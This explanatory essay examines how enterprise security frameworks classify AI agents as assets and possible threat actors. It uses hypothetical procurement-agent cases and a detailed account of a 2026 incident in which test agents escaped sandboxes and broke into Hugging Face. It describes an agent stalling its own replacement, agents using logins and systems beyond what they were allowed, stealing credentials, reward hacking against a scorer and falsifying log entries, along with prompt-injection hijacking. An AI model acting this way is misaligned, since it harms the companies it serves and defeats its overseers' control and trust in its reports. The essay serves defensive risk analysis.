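# Enterprise Security Frameworks and the AI System as Both Asset and Threat Actor

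## How companies describe security threats, and what a deployed AI agent is

Enterprise security means protecting a company's money, data, equipment and services from theft, damage and interruption. Large organisations use frameworks, which are shared vocabularies and procedures for deciding what needs protection, what could harm it and how much to spend on preventing that harm. Most of these frameworks were developed when people made a company's decisions and software followed fixed rules. Companies now also run AI agents, systems in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. A company protects an agent because it is valuable, but the agent also holds logins and spending authority, so it can cause a loss itself. Security staff therefore have to decide where agents belong in their existing records.

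### The basic terms

An asset is anything whose theft, alteration, destruction or unavailability would harm the organisation. In its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) counts personnel, equipment and even reputation among assets. A threat is any circumstance or event that could harm an asset. The same event can have very different sources. In NIST's example, a server may go offline because of an outside attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure.

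Threat actors are usually people or groups, and whether a program can also be one depends on the definition. NIST's glossary gives several definitions of *threat actor*. One covers only "an individual or a group posing a threat", which excludes programs, but another includes them because it covers any source of risk that can result in harm.

A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat source could exploit on purpose or trigger by accident, and the definitions in NIST's *vulnerability* entry cover both cases. A control is a safeguard that prevents such events, detects them or repairs the damage. Risk combines estimates of how likely a harmful event is and how much harm it would do.

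Least privilege, a control that comes up often below, is the rule that an identity gets only the access its task requires. An identity is an account that a computer system recognises, whether a person or a program uses it. One definition in NIST's *least privilege* extends the rule to "processes acting on behalf of users", so it already applies to software as well as staff.

### Four records in one company

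Suppose a manufacturer pays several hundred suppliers. Its security team keeps an asset inventory, a list of the company's hardware, software, data and bought-in services, ranked by how much the business depends on each. The payment system and the contract archive are near the top.

The team also builds a threat model for the important systems. In *Threat Modeling*, an introduction to the method as Microsoft practised it, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues describe this as a methodical review of a design to find its security problems. The team starts by drawing a data-flow diagram. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* defines the standard parts. Processes receive data and change or redirect it, data stores hold it, and data flows move it. External entities are the people and systems outside the company's direct control. Dotted lines mark trust boundaries, where data or requests pass between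 parts that the company trusts to different degrees. For example, a supplier's email crosses a trust boundary when it enters the company's mail server. The team then asks what could go wrong at each part of the diagram, often using a checklist such as STRIDE, which names six types of threat.

The team records its findings in a risk register, a table with one row for each risk. The template in NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) has columns for a description, likelihood, impact, the planned response and its cost, and the name of the person responsible for the risk. One row at the manufacturer might describe an outsider who poses as a supplier and persuades a payments clerk to change the supplier's bank details, so that the company pays a fraudster. NIST defines exposure as likelihood multiplied by impact. If the team estimates a 10% chance per year of a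 $50,000 loss, the exposure is $5,000 a year. Many companies use only the ratings "high", "moderate" and "low"; others use a numerical method such as FAIR, which expresses risk as the probable frequency and size of future losses.

An access review is a periodic check of whether each identity still needs its permissions. When a payments clerk moves to marketing, the review should catch that the clerk can still approve invoices.

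These records depend on one another. NIST (2024) asks for all of them in version 2.0 of its Cybersecurity Framework, which covers inventories of assets, a record of threats with their likelihoods and impacts, and permissions that the company reviews and keeps to the minimum. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), where ERM stands for enterprise risk management, lists what each row of the register needs: an asset, a threat to that asset, a vulnerability that makes the threat possible, and a consequence. The asset comes from the inventory, and most of the rest comes from the threat model. The access review also contributes, because a leftover permission is a vulnerability and removing it is a control.

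NIST warns that a risk the team fails to identify at the start will be missing from all later analysis. If the threat model has no category for a kind of actor, the register will have no row for it, and nobody will own the risk or ask for money to reduce it.

### The parts of an AI agent

In May 2026, six government cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on AI agents, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. For security purposes, its description of an agent can be reduced to five parts.

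The central part of an agent is the model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. It cannot pay an invoice or open a file on its own. The company's standing instructions set out the agent's job and its limits. Memory is what the system stores from earlier work and later feeds back to the model. Tools are software, such as a mail reader, a search function or a payment interface, through which the agent affects anything outside itself. Credentials are the keys and logins that give those tools access to the company's systems.

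The parts work in a loop, which starts with an event such as the arrival of an email. Ordinary software combines the instructions, any relevant memory and the email into one body of text, called the context, and passes it to the model. The model produces a next step, such as a request to search the contract archive for the sender's name. The software runs that search with the agent's credentials, adds the result to the context and passes it back to the model. This repeats until the task is finished or a limit stops it. Nobody wrote the sequence of steps in advance. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners point out that the same prompt can lead to different actions on different occasions, because the model's output has a random element and the surrounding context varies. A successful test is therefore weaker evidence about an agent than about a conventional program.

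The loop also exposes the agent to prompt injection, an attack that conventional software does not face in this form. An attacker places text where the model will read it, worded so that the model treats it as an instruction. This can work because the company's instructions and a stranger's email reach the model as text in the same context, and no technical barrier guarantees that the model will follow the instructions and treat the email only as information. The attacker needs no password, only a way to get text to the agent, and anyone who knows the address can email an agent that reads incoming mail. The agencies give the example of a phishing email that causes a mail-monitoring agent to download malicious software. They recommend filtering inputs and ranking instructions by source, but say that input controls protect only partially.

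### A procurement agent in four cases

In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and checks the agent's permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on its output. An outsider then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate, because every action takes place under a trusted identity.

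A more limited version of that agent is enough to distinguish the ways things can go wrong. Suppose the manufacturer deploys an agent that reads supplier email, searches the contract archive and approves payments of up to $10,000. Larger payments go to the finance manager. The agent has its own login, and its instructions are to pay valid invoices by their due dates.

An agent can make a plain error. For example, a supplier emails a quotation for $6,000 of spare parts, and the agent processes it as an invoice and approves the payment. Nobody, including the supplier, intended this, and the agent stayed within its permissions because the sum was within its limit. The agencies treat such mistakes as routine because language models often get things wrong and may fill a gap in their information with something plausible.

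**A hijacked agent.** An outsider sends an email that looks like a supplier's and contains a prompt injection. The agent approves a $9,500 payment to an account the outsider controls. This time someone wanted the result. The outsider has no right to move the company's money, but the agent does, and it again stays within its permissions. Security specialists call this a confused deputy, a trusted program whose privileges serve someone who lacks them. The entry in the payment log looks the same as the one for the spare parts, with a valid login and an amount below the limit.

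**An overreaching agent.** An invoice for $14,000 falls due while the finance manager is on leave. The agent approves it with the manager's login, which it could access but was not authorized to use. The company wanted the invoice paid, but not this way, and no outsider was involved. The agent exceeded its permissions, but the payment system records an ordinary approval by the manager.

Overreach can be harder to see than that. The agencies describe an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might switch off security updates because they require restarts. The agent may well have technical permission to change update settings, but not its owner's consent to use that permission for this purpose. Whether it exceeded its permissions therefore depends on whether "permissions" means what the access system allows or what the owner authorised. An access review usually covers only what the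 system allows.

**An adversarial agent.** The manufacturer decides to replace the agent with another vendor's product. When that vendor's first invoices arrive, the agent holds them back and reports that paperwork is missing, which delays the changeover by several months. No employee or outsider wanted the delay. The agent's actions served its own continued operation, a goal the company had never given it and would have rejected. Yet querying invoices is part of its job, and its login permitted every step. The agent never triggered the payment limit, the company's main control over it.

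This last case is the most speculative of the four. The agencies write that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, and that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid shutdown or constraint, but they don't link either claim to a particular deployment.

In three of the four cases the agent did nothing that the access system would have refused, so the company cannot tell them apart by checking permissions alone. It still needs to distinguish them because the remedies differ. Better document checks would deal with the misread quotation but do little about the hijacking, which is possible because strangers can put text in front of an agent with spending authority. The overreaching agent needs tighter access and clearer limits. With the adversarial agent, the company would also have to stop relying on the agent's own reports, which an investigator would consult early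 in the other cases.

### Property and actor at once

The procurement agent belongs in the asset inventory because the manufacturer has paid to set it up and would lose working time without it. Its memory holds suppliers' details, its instructions may reveal how the company negotiates, and its credentials give access to the payment system. The agencies observe that this concentration of data and credentials makes agents attractive targets. But the agent is an identity that can cause a loss, so it also belongs among the sources of threat.

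Most frameworks give each thing in a diagram one role. An agent drawn inside the company's systems is a process. Hernan and colleagues list all six STRIDE threats against processes, and in their worked example they look mainly for what an attacker might do to a process or through it. An agent drawn as an external entity sits across a trust boundary, and the analyst assumes nothing about how it will behave. The right role depends on the system under study. In Microsoft's *threat modeling once again*, an application that calls a programming interface is an external entity when the team is modelling the interface, and the interface is the external entity when the team is modelling the application. The manufacturer could therefore draw two diagrams, one of the agent with the payment system outside it and one of the payment system with the agent outside. If it draws only one, it has to choose,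 and the natural choice for software the company runs is the trusted side. Hernan and colleagues note that a strict theorist would see no need to worry about anything there. They would still examine such parts, since anything can fail, but with less effort than the exposed ones.

NIST lists people among a company's assets and insiders among the threats to it, but it does not treat software as a threat actor in the same way. In NIST's example of a threat analysis, the insider who diverts payments for personal gain has the motivation "intentional", while the software defect that corrupts a database of financial transactions has the motivation "n/a". This distinction also affects how NIST estimates likelihood. It uses the adversary's intent, capability and choice of target for adversarial threats, and past evidence and similar data for all others.

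The misread quotation fits the row for software defects, and the hijacking fits a row for outsiders. The manufacturer would have to put the agent that used the manager's login, or the one that held back a competitor's invoices, in either a row for software with no motivation or a row for human insiders.

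## Whether a system without malice can be a threat actor

The manufacturer's trouble with its risk register comes partly from the word *actor*. NIST's broadest term is *threat source*, which covers both the deliberate exploitation of a weakness and a situation that may trigger one by accident, such as a burst pipe above the server room. A threat actor is a source that causes harm by doing something, and definitions differ on whether it must also intend harm. One entry in the NIST glossary defines threat actors as "instigators of risks with the capability to do harm", without mentioning intent. Anyone who lists an AI agent as a threat actor needs a definition of this kind, under which a threat actor is any person, group or system whose actions can cause a loss.

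A company can define "threat actor" to include or exclude systems without malice, but the choice matters because it determines which questions staff ask about a risk and which defences they pay for.

### NIST's four types of threat source

NIST's 2012 guide to risk assessment sorts threat sources into four types. Adversarial sources are individuals, groups, organisations and states that seek to exploit a company's dependence on its computer systems. They include outsiders, insiders with varying privileges, competitors, suppliers and customers. Accidental sources are people who make mistakes in their everyday work. Structural sources are failures of equipment, environmental controls or software caused by age, exhausted resources or other conditions outside the expected range. Environmental sources are natural disasters and failures of outside infrastructure, such as the power grid.

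The guide rates the three non-adversarial types on a single scale, the range of effects, and ties their likelihood to frequency. A "moderate" likelihood, for example, means between one and ten occurrences a year. The guide rates adversaries on three scales. Capability covers expertise, resources and opportunities to attack. Intent covers how much damage the adversary seeks and how much it cares about staying hidden. Targeting covers how closely it has studied this particular company. The analyst uses these ratings to judge how likely the adversary is to start an attack, and the guide attaches no frequencies to that judgement.

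### Where the procurement agent fits

Even a plain error fits NIST's threat types imperfectly. The agent that paid $6,000 against a quotation made a mistake a clerk might make, but the accidental type covers only individuals. The structural type covers software, but only when it fails outside its expected conditions, and the company bought the agent to read supplier email. The choice matters little, because both types require the same assessment of frequency and effects.

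Measuring that frequency takes many runs because an agent's actions vary from one run to the next. *RFC AI Agent Security*, a reply from Princeton researchers to a NIST consultation, reports that such variation is frequent even under identical conditions. It adds that an agent can threaten security without being misaligned, that is, without pursuing goals its owner did not intend. That is right, but this inconsistency is still like an accident in that it does not get worse in response to the company adding a second check on invoices.

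The $9,500 hijacking belongs under adversarial sources, with the outsider as the adversary. The outsider is hard to rate on the capability scale. Someone who can write a plausible email may have little expertise and no access, which suggests a low rating, but the agent supplies the expertise and access. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes an attacker who can influence an agent as gaining a sophisticated actor already inside the target environment. The analyst therefore has to rate the outsider and the agent together.

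The agent that used the finance manager's login fits none of the guide's categories. It made no mistake in the guide's sense, since its instructions called for the payment, and it did not seek to exploit the company. The same can be true of a person, such as a clerk who borrows a colleague's password to pay a supplier on time and is neither careless nor hostile. The nearest entry in the guide's list of non-adversarial events is an administrator who mistakenly gives a user too much access. That might explain why the agent had access to the login, but not why it used it.

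The agent that held back a rival vendor's invoices looks most like a privileged insider. NIST defines an adversary as an individual, group, organisation or government that "conducts or has the intent to conduct detrimental activities". Conduct alone is therefore enough, but software is not on the list. Even if the manufacturer overlooks that, it will have trouble rating the agent on the scales for intent and targeting. The lowest intent rating still describes an adversary that seeks to disrupt or deface the company's systems and doesn't mind being noticed, and no rating covers a source that causes loss while pursuing some other end. The targeting scale is hard to apply because the agent never singled out the manufacturer, which suggests the lowest rating, yet it can search the whole contract archive, which few outsiders could do after months of preparation.

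*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls such a case an "agentic insider threat" and argues that classifications by threat type regularly misplace it because there is no external adversary. The survey also states that no test before deployment can detect such an agent. This follows from how the survey defines the agent, as one that behaves correctly in tests and diverges only in use. It does not show how many agents fit that definition.

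Newer lists can have the same gap as the 2012 guide. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, lists five classes of adversary: people who try to make the agent misbehave or reveal information, providers of malicious content, supply-chain attackers, insiders such as developers, and outside services that an attacker has taken over. A team working from that list would guard everything around the agent but not consider what the agent might do unprompted. NIST itself went further in January 2026, when it asked for public comment on agent security. Its request listed attacks through malicious data, models that someone had tampered with, and, as a separate risk, models that harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs".

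The 2012 guide presents its four types as an example for organisations to adapt, so a company can add a type for AI agents and still follow the guide. The company would then have to decide whether to assess the new type by counting past events, as it does for accidents, or by using its methods for adversaries.

### The argument from adaptation

The case for using an adversary's methods does not depend on malice. It runs as follows:

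1. Defences against accidents assume that the source of harm does not adapt to them.
2. A capable agent does adapt. When a control blocks one route to its goal, it may find another.
3. Whether a defence works depends on how the source responds to it, whatever the reason for the response.
4. A company should therefore choose its defences against a capable agent as it would against an adversary, whatever the agent "intends".

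A backup disk protects against the failure of the main disk because adding the backup does not change how the main disk fails. A company can therefore look up how often disks fail, buy a control that halves the losses and expect the saving to last. It can't expect the same with adversaries, because they respond to a safeguard by waiting, choosing a less protected target, adding resources or changing their method. NIST calls this *threat shifting*. Its definition mentions only adversaries, which is too narrow, because people who mean no harm also work around safeguards, as employees do when they prop open a door because its lock slows them down.

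The claim that agents adapt is empirical, and the loop described earlier makes it plausible. When the payment system refuses a $14,000 payment, the model receives the refusal as text and produces another step, which may be a message to the finance manager or a search for another way to pay. Nobody needs to have programmed that search. Using the manager's login was a change of method in NIST's sense. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe behaviour resembling two other forms of shifting. Some agents can create further agents to handle parts of a task, which adds resources, and agents may behave differently during an evaluation, which is a change of timing. The agencies also write that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives, though they cite no cases. In *The model may not be your biggest risk*, Lorica (2026) points to a case in which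 OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The claim is still a matter of degree. An agent that reports the refusal and stops has not adapted in the relevant way. Security staff therefore need to know a model's propensity, or how often it takes a given kind of harmful action when it has the opportunity. Propensity could replace intent on NIST's scales, since it describes conduct and requires no view about motives. However, unlike a disk's failure rate, it may change when the company changes the controls.

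The third premise is too broad. A payment limit that the agent can get round is inadequate whether the agent was helping a thief or trying to meet a due date, but the agent's reason does matter for other remedies. If the manufacturer had named a deputy to approve large payments during the manager's leave, the agent would have had a permitted way to finish its task and might never have used the login, though a deputy would not have stopped a thief. The argument therefore supports testing controls as if against an adversary, for instance by having someone try to get round each one, and keeping the controls and logs out of the agent's reach. It gives no reason to ignore easy remedies that work only on a source without hostile aims.

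Another argument supports much the same conclusion without assuming that agents adapt on their own. Outsiders can hijack the agent, so the manufacturer needs strong defences around it anyway. According to *AI Security Priorities*, most of the work on attacker-directed agents would also help if a model began to act as an attacker on its own. The overlap is incomplete because some defences, such as filters on incoming email, reduce hijackings but would do nothing about the invoices the agent held back. Limits on what the agent can do help in both cases.

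Mannix (2026), in *Why AI agents are like staff you can’t trust*, also urges risk managers to take a more adversarial approach, but because generative AI is uncertain. Uncertainty is a weaker reason than adaptation, since engineers plan for uncertain hazards such as earthquakes without treating them as adversaries.

### Three objections

DTEX, a company that sells insider-risk software, writes that agents are not malicious and "do not form grievance or intent". Investigators therefore can't look for a motive, as they traditionally have with human insiders. DTEX still argues that broad permissions and untrusted inputs are enough to turn an agent's small mistake into a serious incident, and that companies should treat agents as "operational actors" with credentials, authority and observable behaviour.

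DTEX's reluctance to consider an agent acting alone limits its classification of incidents, which has four patterns. In *collusion* and *adversarial use*, a malicious person works through an agent. In *compromised agent*, a well-meaning person relies on an agent that an outsider has influenced. In *misaligned normal use*, neither the person nor the agent has harmful intent. The misread quotation, the borrowed login and the withheld invoices would all fall into that last pattern, although the manufacturer would respond to each differently. The patterns are also hard to reconcile with DTEX's own premise, since its description of collusion allows for a "malicious or manipulated agent".

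Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify old risks through the access they inherit. Centric Consulting makes a similar case in more detail. Companies copy permissions from one employee to the next, let people keep their old access when they change roles, and share files "temporarily" without ever reviewing them. An agent then surfaces information that was safe only because it was tedious to find. On this view, the remedy is to clean up access, and treating agents as a new kind of threat actor would be a distraction.

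The objection explains the manager's login well, since the agent could use it only because someone had left it accessible. But risk depends on both a weakness and a source that may exploit it, so an old weakness becomes more dangerous when a more active source arrives. Staff might overlook a leftover permission for years, while an agent looking for a way to finish its task might use it in its first week. Centric Consulting concedes this when it says that AI can exploit these shortcuts at machine speed. The withheld invoices are harder for the objection to explain, because the agent used only the access its job required, and even a perfect clean-up of permissions would have left that access in place.

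Calling software an actor excuses the people responsible for its setup. Lorica thinks the word "rogue" explains little about the behaviour in the Hugging Face intrusion. Safety filters were off for the exercise and the network isolation was weaker than assumed, both because of decisions about architecture and configuration. Lorica also argues that access can matter more than ability, so a weak model with permission to change many systems may be more dangerous than a capable one under strict limits. If an incident report ends with "the agent went rogue", people may well not ask who granted the access.

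But identifying the source of a harm and deciding who must answer for it are separate tasks. The risk register already has a column for the person responsible for each risk, and companies have long listed dishonest employees as threats while remaining responsible for supervising them. Trent (2026), in *Don't Anoint the Agents*, a post about agents in security teams, argues that a company that delegates a task keeps the accountability for it. The objection is better treated as a rule that any register row listing an agent as the source should also name the person who approved its access.

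### What the six agencies advise

The May 2026 guidance from six national agencies sorts the risks into five categories and illustrates each with a scenario. It does not state outright whether an agent can be a threat actor.

| Risk category | What it covers | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Agents with more access than they need, and stolen or false agent identities | An outsider gains a purchasing agent's privileges through a minor tool |
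| Design and configuration | Unvetted components, weak separation between systems, permission checks only at start-up | An attacker takes over a scheduling component in a customer-support system and reaches billing and refunds |
| Behaviour | Agents that act unexpectedly, cause harm or become exploitable | An insider asks a patching agent to install an update and also delete the firewall logs, and it does both |
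| Structural | Faults that spread through connected agents and tools | Agents pass unclear tasks back and forth, accept one another's false outputs and select a harmful tool |
| Accountability | Actions whose cause nobody can trace | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and the logs do not show which one caused it |

The first three scenarios, including the one for behaviour, all involve a malicious person. But the text on behaviour also describes harm that needs no malice, only a training process that rewards the wrong thing. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners discuss *specification gaming*, in which an agent meets its goal as literally stated but defeats the purpose or creates a security weakness. Their example is the agent that switched off security updates to maximise uptime. They link deceptive behaviour partly to designers optimising agents for performance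 on key tests, which can lead the agents to adapt their behaviour to the situation. An agent may also conceal a vulnerability it has found instead of reporting it.

The agencies apply the term *insider threat* more narrowly, to an agent that an attacker has compromised. The attacker can use the agent's legitimate access to take data or disable defences while the agent appears to work normally. Their passage on "rogue agents" also concerns compromise. Elsewhere they write of "malicious or compromised agents", which suggests that an agent could be malicious without anyone having compromised it, but they do not develop the idea.

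Their best practices, which cover design, development, deployment and operation, come closer to the argument from adaptation. Many would suit any software with access to money or data, such as short-lived credentials and human approval for actions with a high impact. Others are hard to explain unless the agent might work against the controls. The agencies recommend that companies:

- keep agents where they cannot write to the logs, and hold any request to delete logs until a person approves it
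- prevent agents from changing their own privileges
- leave it to designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when an action needs human approval
- compare an agent's stated intentions with its observed behaviour, and its reports with independent monitoring
- test regularly whether the agent can get past its guardrails, its monitors and the human approval steps.

Restricting an AI agent's access to logs so that it can't hide its own failure suggests that it is being treated as an actor, because no one takes this precaution with a disk drive. But most of the measures the agencies recommend would also help against a hijacked agent, so they don't prove that the agencies regard an uncompromised agent as an actor. A company that followed them would still have most of the defences the argument calls for.

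The agencies want companies to manage all this within their existing security frameworks. They reason that AI systems run on ordinary hardware, software and networks and face many of the same threats as other systems, so principles such as layered defences and continuous monitoring still apply. But they acknowledge that controls designed for people do not always carry over to agents, that the relevant standards are immature, and that existing catalogues of threats may miss attacks that only agents face. They recommend adding system-theoretic analysis, which looks for failures in the interactions between components. NIST's request for comment, as printed in the Federal Register (2026), likewise describes some organisations applying established principles such as least privilege to their agents, and others using newer methods, such as ranking instructions by priority.

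The agencies' firmest advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, never grant them broad or unrestricted access, and consider whether a simpler solution would do, including dropping a low-value process altogether. This avoids the problem with NIST's intent scale, because a company can limit how much it would lose even if nobody can say how likely an agent is to act against its owner. The rule excludes much of the work companies want agents for, and the agencies accept this. Until evaluation methods and standards mature, they advise companies to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. An agent that pays out $10,000 at a time without approval would be hard to defend under that advice, but the manufacturer could let the agent prepare the payments and have a clerk release them.

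## What AI agents did in the incidents of 2026

In May 2026, agents at OpenAI began using an internal software repository in ways nobody at the company had planned. By mid-July, about 700 agents had taken part in a break-in at Hugging Face. The case is a hard test of the categories above because no outsider steered the agents and the evidence is unusually detailed. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an independent account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

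### A test with the safeguards reduced

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into computer systems. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must use a specified weakness in a target program to retrieve a piece of data as proof of success. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 95% of those later involved in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

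OpenAI had turned off the filters that stop its public models from doing dangerous cyber work, because the filters would have hidden what the models could do. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and the automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses in its products. Containment therefore depended on the sandbox, an isolated computing environment, in which each agent worked. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with each other, but they were allowed to use one shared service, the repository from which they installed software, and many used the same login for it.

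### Warning signs from May to July

The first signs came from training runs, not from the security test. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the repository. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note in the repository asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the repository into a message board. The shared login let them write there, so they did not have to break into anything. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and around that time an internal team at OpenAI noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.

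On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the repository. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the repository to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

It continued for another week, until the agents' traffic took the repository down late on 4 July. This time responders discovered the administrator takeover. They rebuilt the repository, removed the shared login from new work and reported the software flaw to its maker. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered that the agents were communicating.

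OpenAI gives no reason for the June advice. The alert may have seemed harmless once it was traced to a test of hacking ability, because such a test is expected to produce traffic that looks like hacking. A New York Times article listed in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* reports that two employees had warned top executives about broader security concerns months earlier and that the executives ignored them.

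### The intrusion and its discovery

Agents reached the internet again on 8 July and set up a new message board. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used exposed credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to run their own code on 41 production servers. They gained administrator-level control of one cluster of machines, obtained further credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In the process, they used other people's accounts and applications at two more companies.

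Hugging Face noticed the intrusion without OpenAI's help and locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, but the company did not yet know whose. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert, this time about the company's internal systems. Agents there gained administrator control of part of its cloud infrastructure that day and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. OpenAI stopped the run. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. They contacted Hugging Face and learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in. OpenAI disclosed the connection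 publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI recognised that its own models were involved nine days after the break-in began and 23 days after the June alert. The discovery depended partly on luck, because the alert that exposed the attack on Hugging Face was about activity on 19 July that OpenAI treats as separate. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since deployed, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. However, it made that judgement in hindsight, and it chose the monitoring after it knew what to look for.

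The official response was still developing in late August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states had asked it to preserve documents. By then OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model.

### Why the agents did it

OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, models that rarely gave up, and messages that drew agents away from their assigned work. Its best evidence is that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (about 22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Unsolved tasks are not necessarily impossible, but Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's developers think 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into in the intended way.

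The 93% figure does not show that frustration with a task was enough to cause the behaviour. Agents with unsolvable tasks also worked longer, which gave them more time to find the board. OpenAI found that participation could rise when it allowed an agent more reasoning, and it allowed some agents far more than its products do.

Training also contributed to this behavior. OpenAI had sometimes rewarded models for *reward hacking*, or earning the reward for a task in a way the designers did not intend. In one training run behind the research model, agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on. The models had therefore learned, in part, that working around a blocked route earns reward. This supports the claim, at least for these models, that capable agents adapt to controls.

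The two reports give different reasons for the agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the right answer to any task without solving it, but wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. The investigators conclude that most of the effort went into fooling the scorer, and that agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. About 30% of the agents whose motives they assessed were mainly after solutions or other agents' records. The difference matters to defenders because an agent trying to pass a check has a reason to tamper with the check, as well as to go wherever the answers are.

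### What the independent investigators found

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but used its models for free in their analysis. Their material included about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. They estimate that 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined it.

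The agents' reasoning often described the attack as outside the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Such reasoning rarely changed what the agents did. One agent refused to take part, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using the stolen access. In a third case, an agent asked the board whether it should email a researcher for access to a dataset, then dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as manipulative. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no case in which an agent did so.

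Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the records, so that the recorded action or result differed from the real one. The examples the investigators saw were small experiments, and the agents' reasoning was about deceiving the scorer, with very little about deceiving people. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding unless those logs are separate from the records the investigators received. Either way, a real incident now supports the agencies' advice to keep agents away from their own logs.

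OpenAI set the dates that the independent report covered and could remove non-public information from it, although the investigators say the report mentions every redaction important to their conclusions. The three investigators had far too much text to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They could not rule out that it misled them. The message counts rest largely on simple text matching, so they are more reliable than the findings about motives.

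### What ordinary safeguards would have changed

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production software and standing instructions can cut this rate more than 100-fold. The report attributes the result to the ChatGPT setup in one place and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in another. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer on some of the records from the attack. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

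These results suggest that propensity depends on the whole deployment, not only on the model. A manufacturer that built its procurement agent on the same model, but with its own software and instructions, could not assume the same reduction. Even a 100-fold reduction can still leave some attacks when there are many runs. If a model attacked outside systems in one run out of 50, the reduction would lower the rate to one in 5,000, and a company that started 50,000 runs should still expect about ten attacks.

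### Insiders to one company, outsiders to the other

The agents were insiders at OpenAI, which had started them and given them a login, and they built the first message board with permissions they already had. They entered Hugging Face as outsiders using stolen credentials. Its staff could detect the intrusion, replace the credentials and lock the agents out without knowing whether anyone had intended harm. OpenAI had the harder problem of recognising that software working on an assigned test was also an intruder.

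OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". It is adding a procedure for misaligned models to its incident plan, with rules on when to escalate and who may stop a run. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. In June, the run continued even though responders knew the activity was real.

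The overreaching agent fits best of the four cases in the procurement example. OpenAI's agents tried to pass their assigned test by forbidden means, as the procurement agent used the finance manager's login. But some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others. Nobody had assigned them the goal of helping other agents, which brings them closer to the adversarial case. Many also acted on messages from others, as a hijacked agent does, but these messages came from other agents, not an outsider.

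One agent found the 14 credentials and posted them where every agent on the board could use them. A risk register that covered only a single overreaching agent would therefore have underestimated the loss. A company that runs many copies of an agent would need to consider what they could do together.

### Other tests that reached real systems

Meta and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic describes its cases as narrower than OpenAI's. Each involved a single instance of Claude that kept to its assigned exercise and did not hide its actions, and in some cases Claude tried to stop. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. But when Anthropic edited one record to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Claude Mythos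 5 still took offensive actions.

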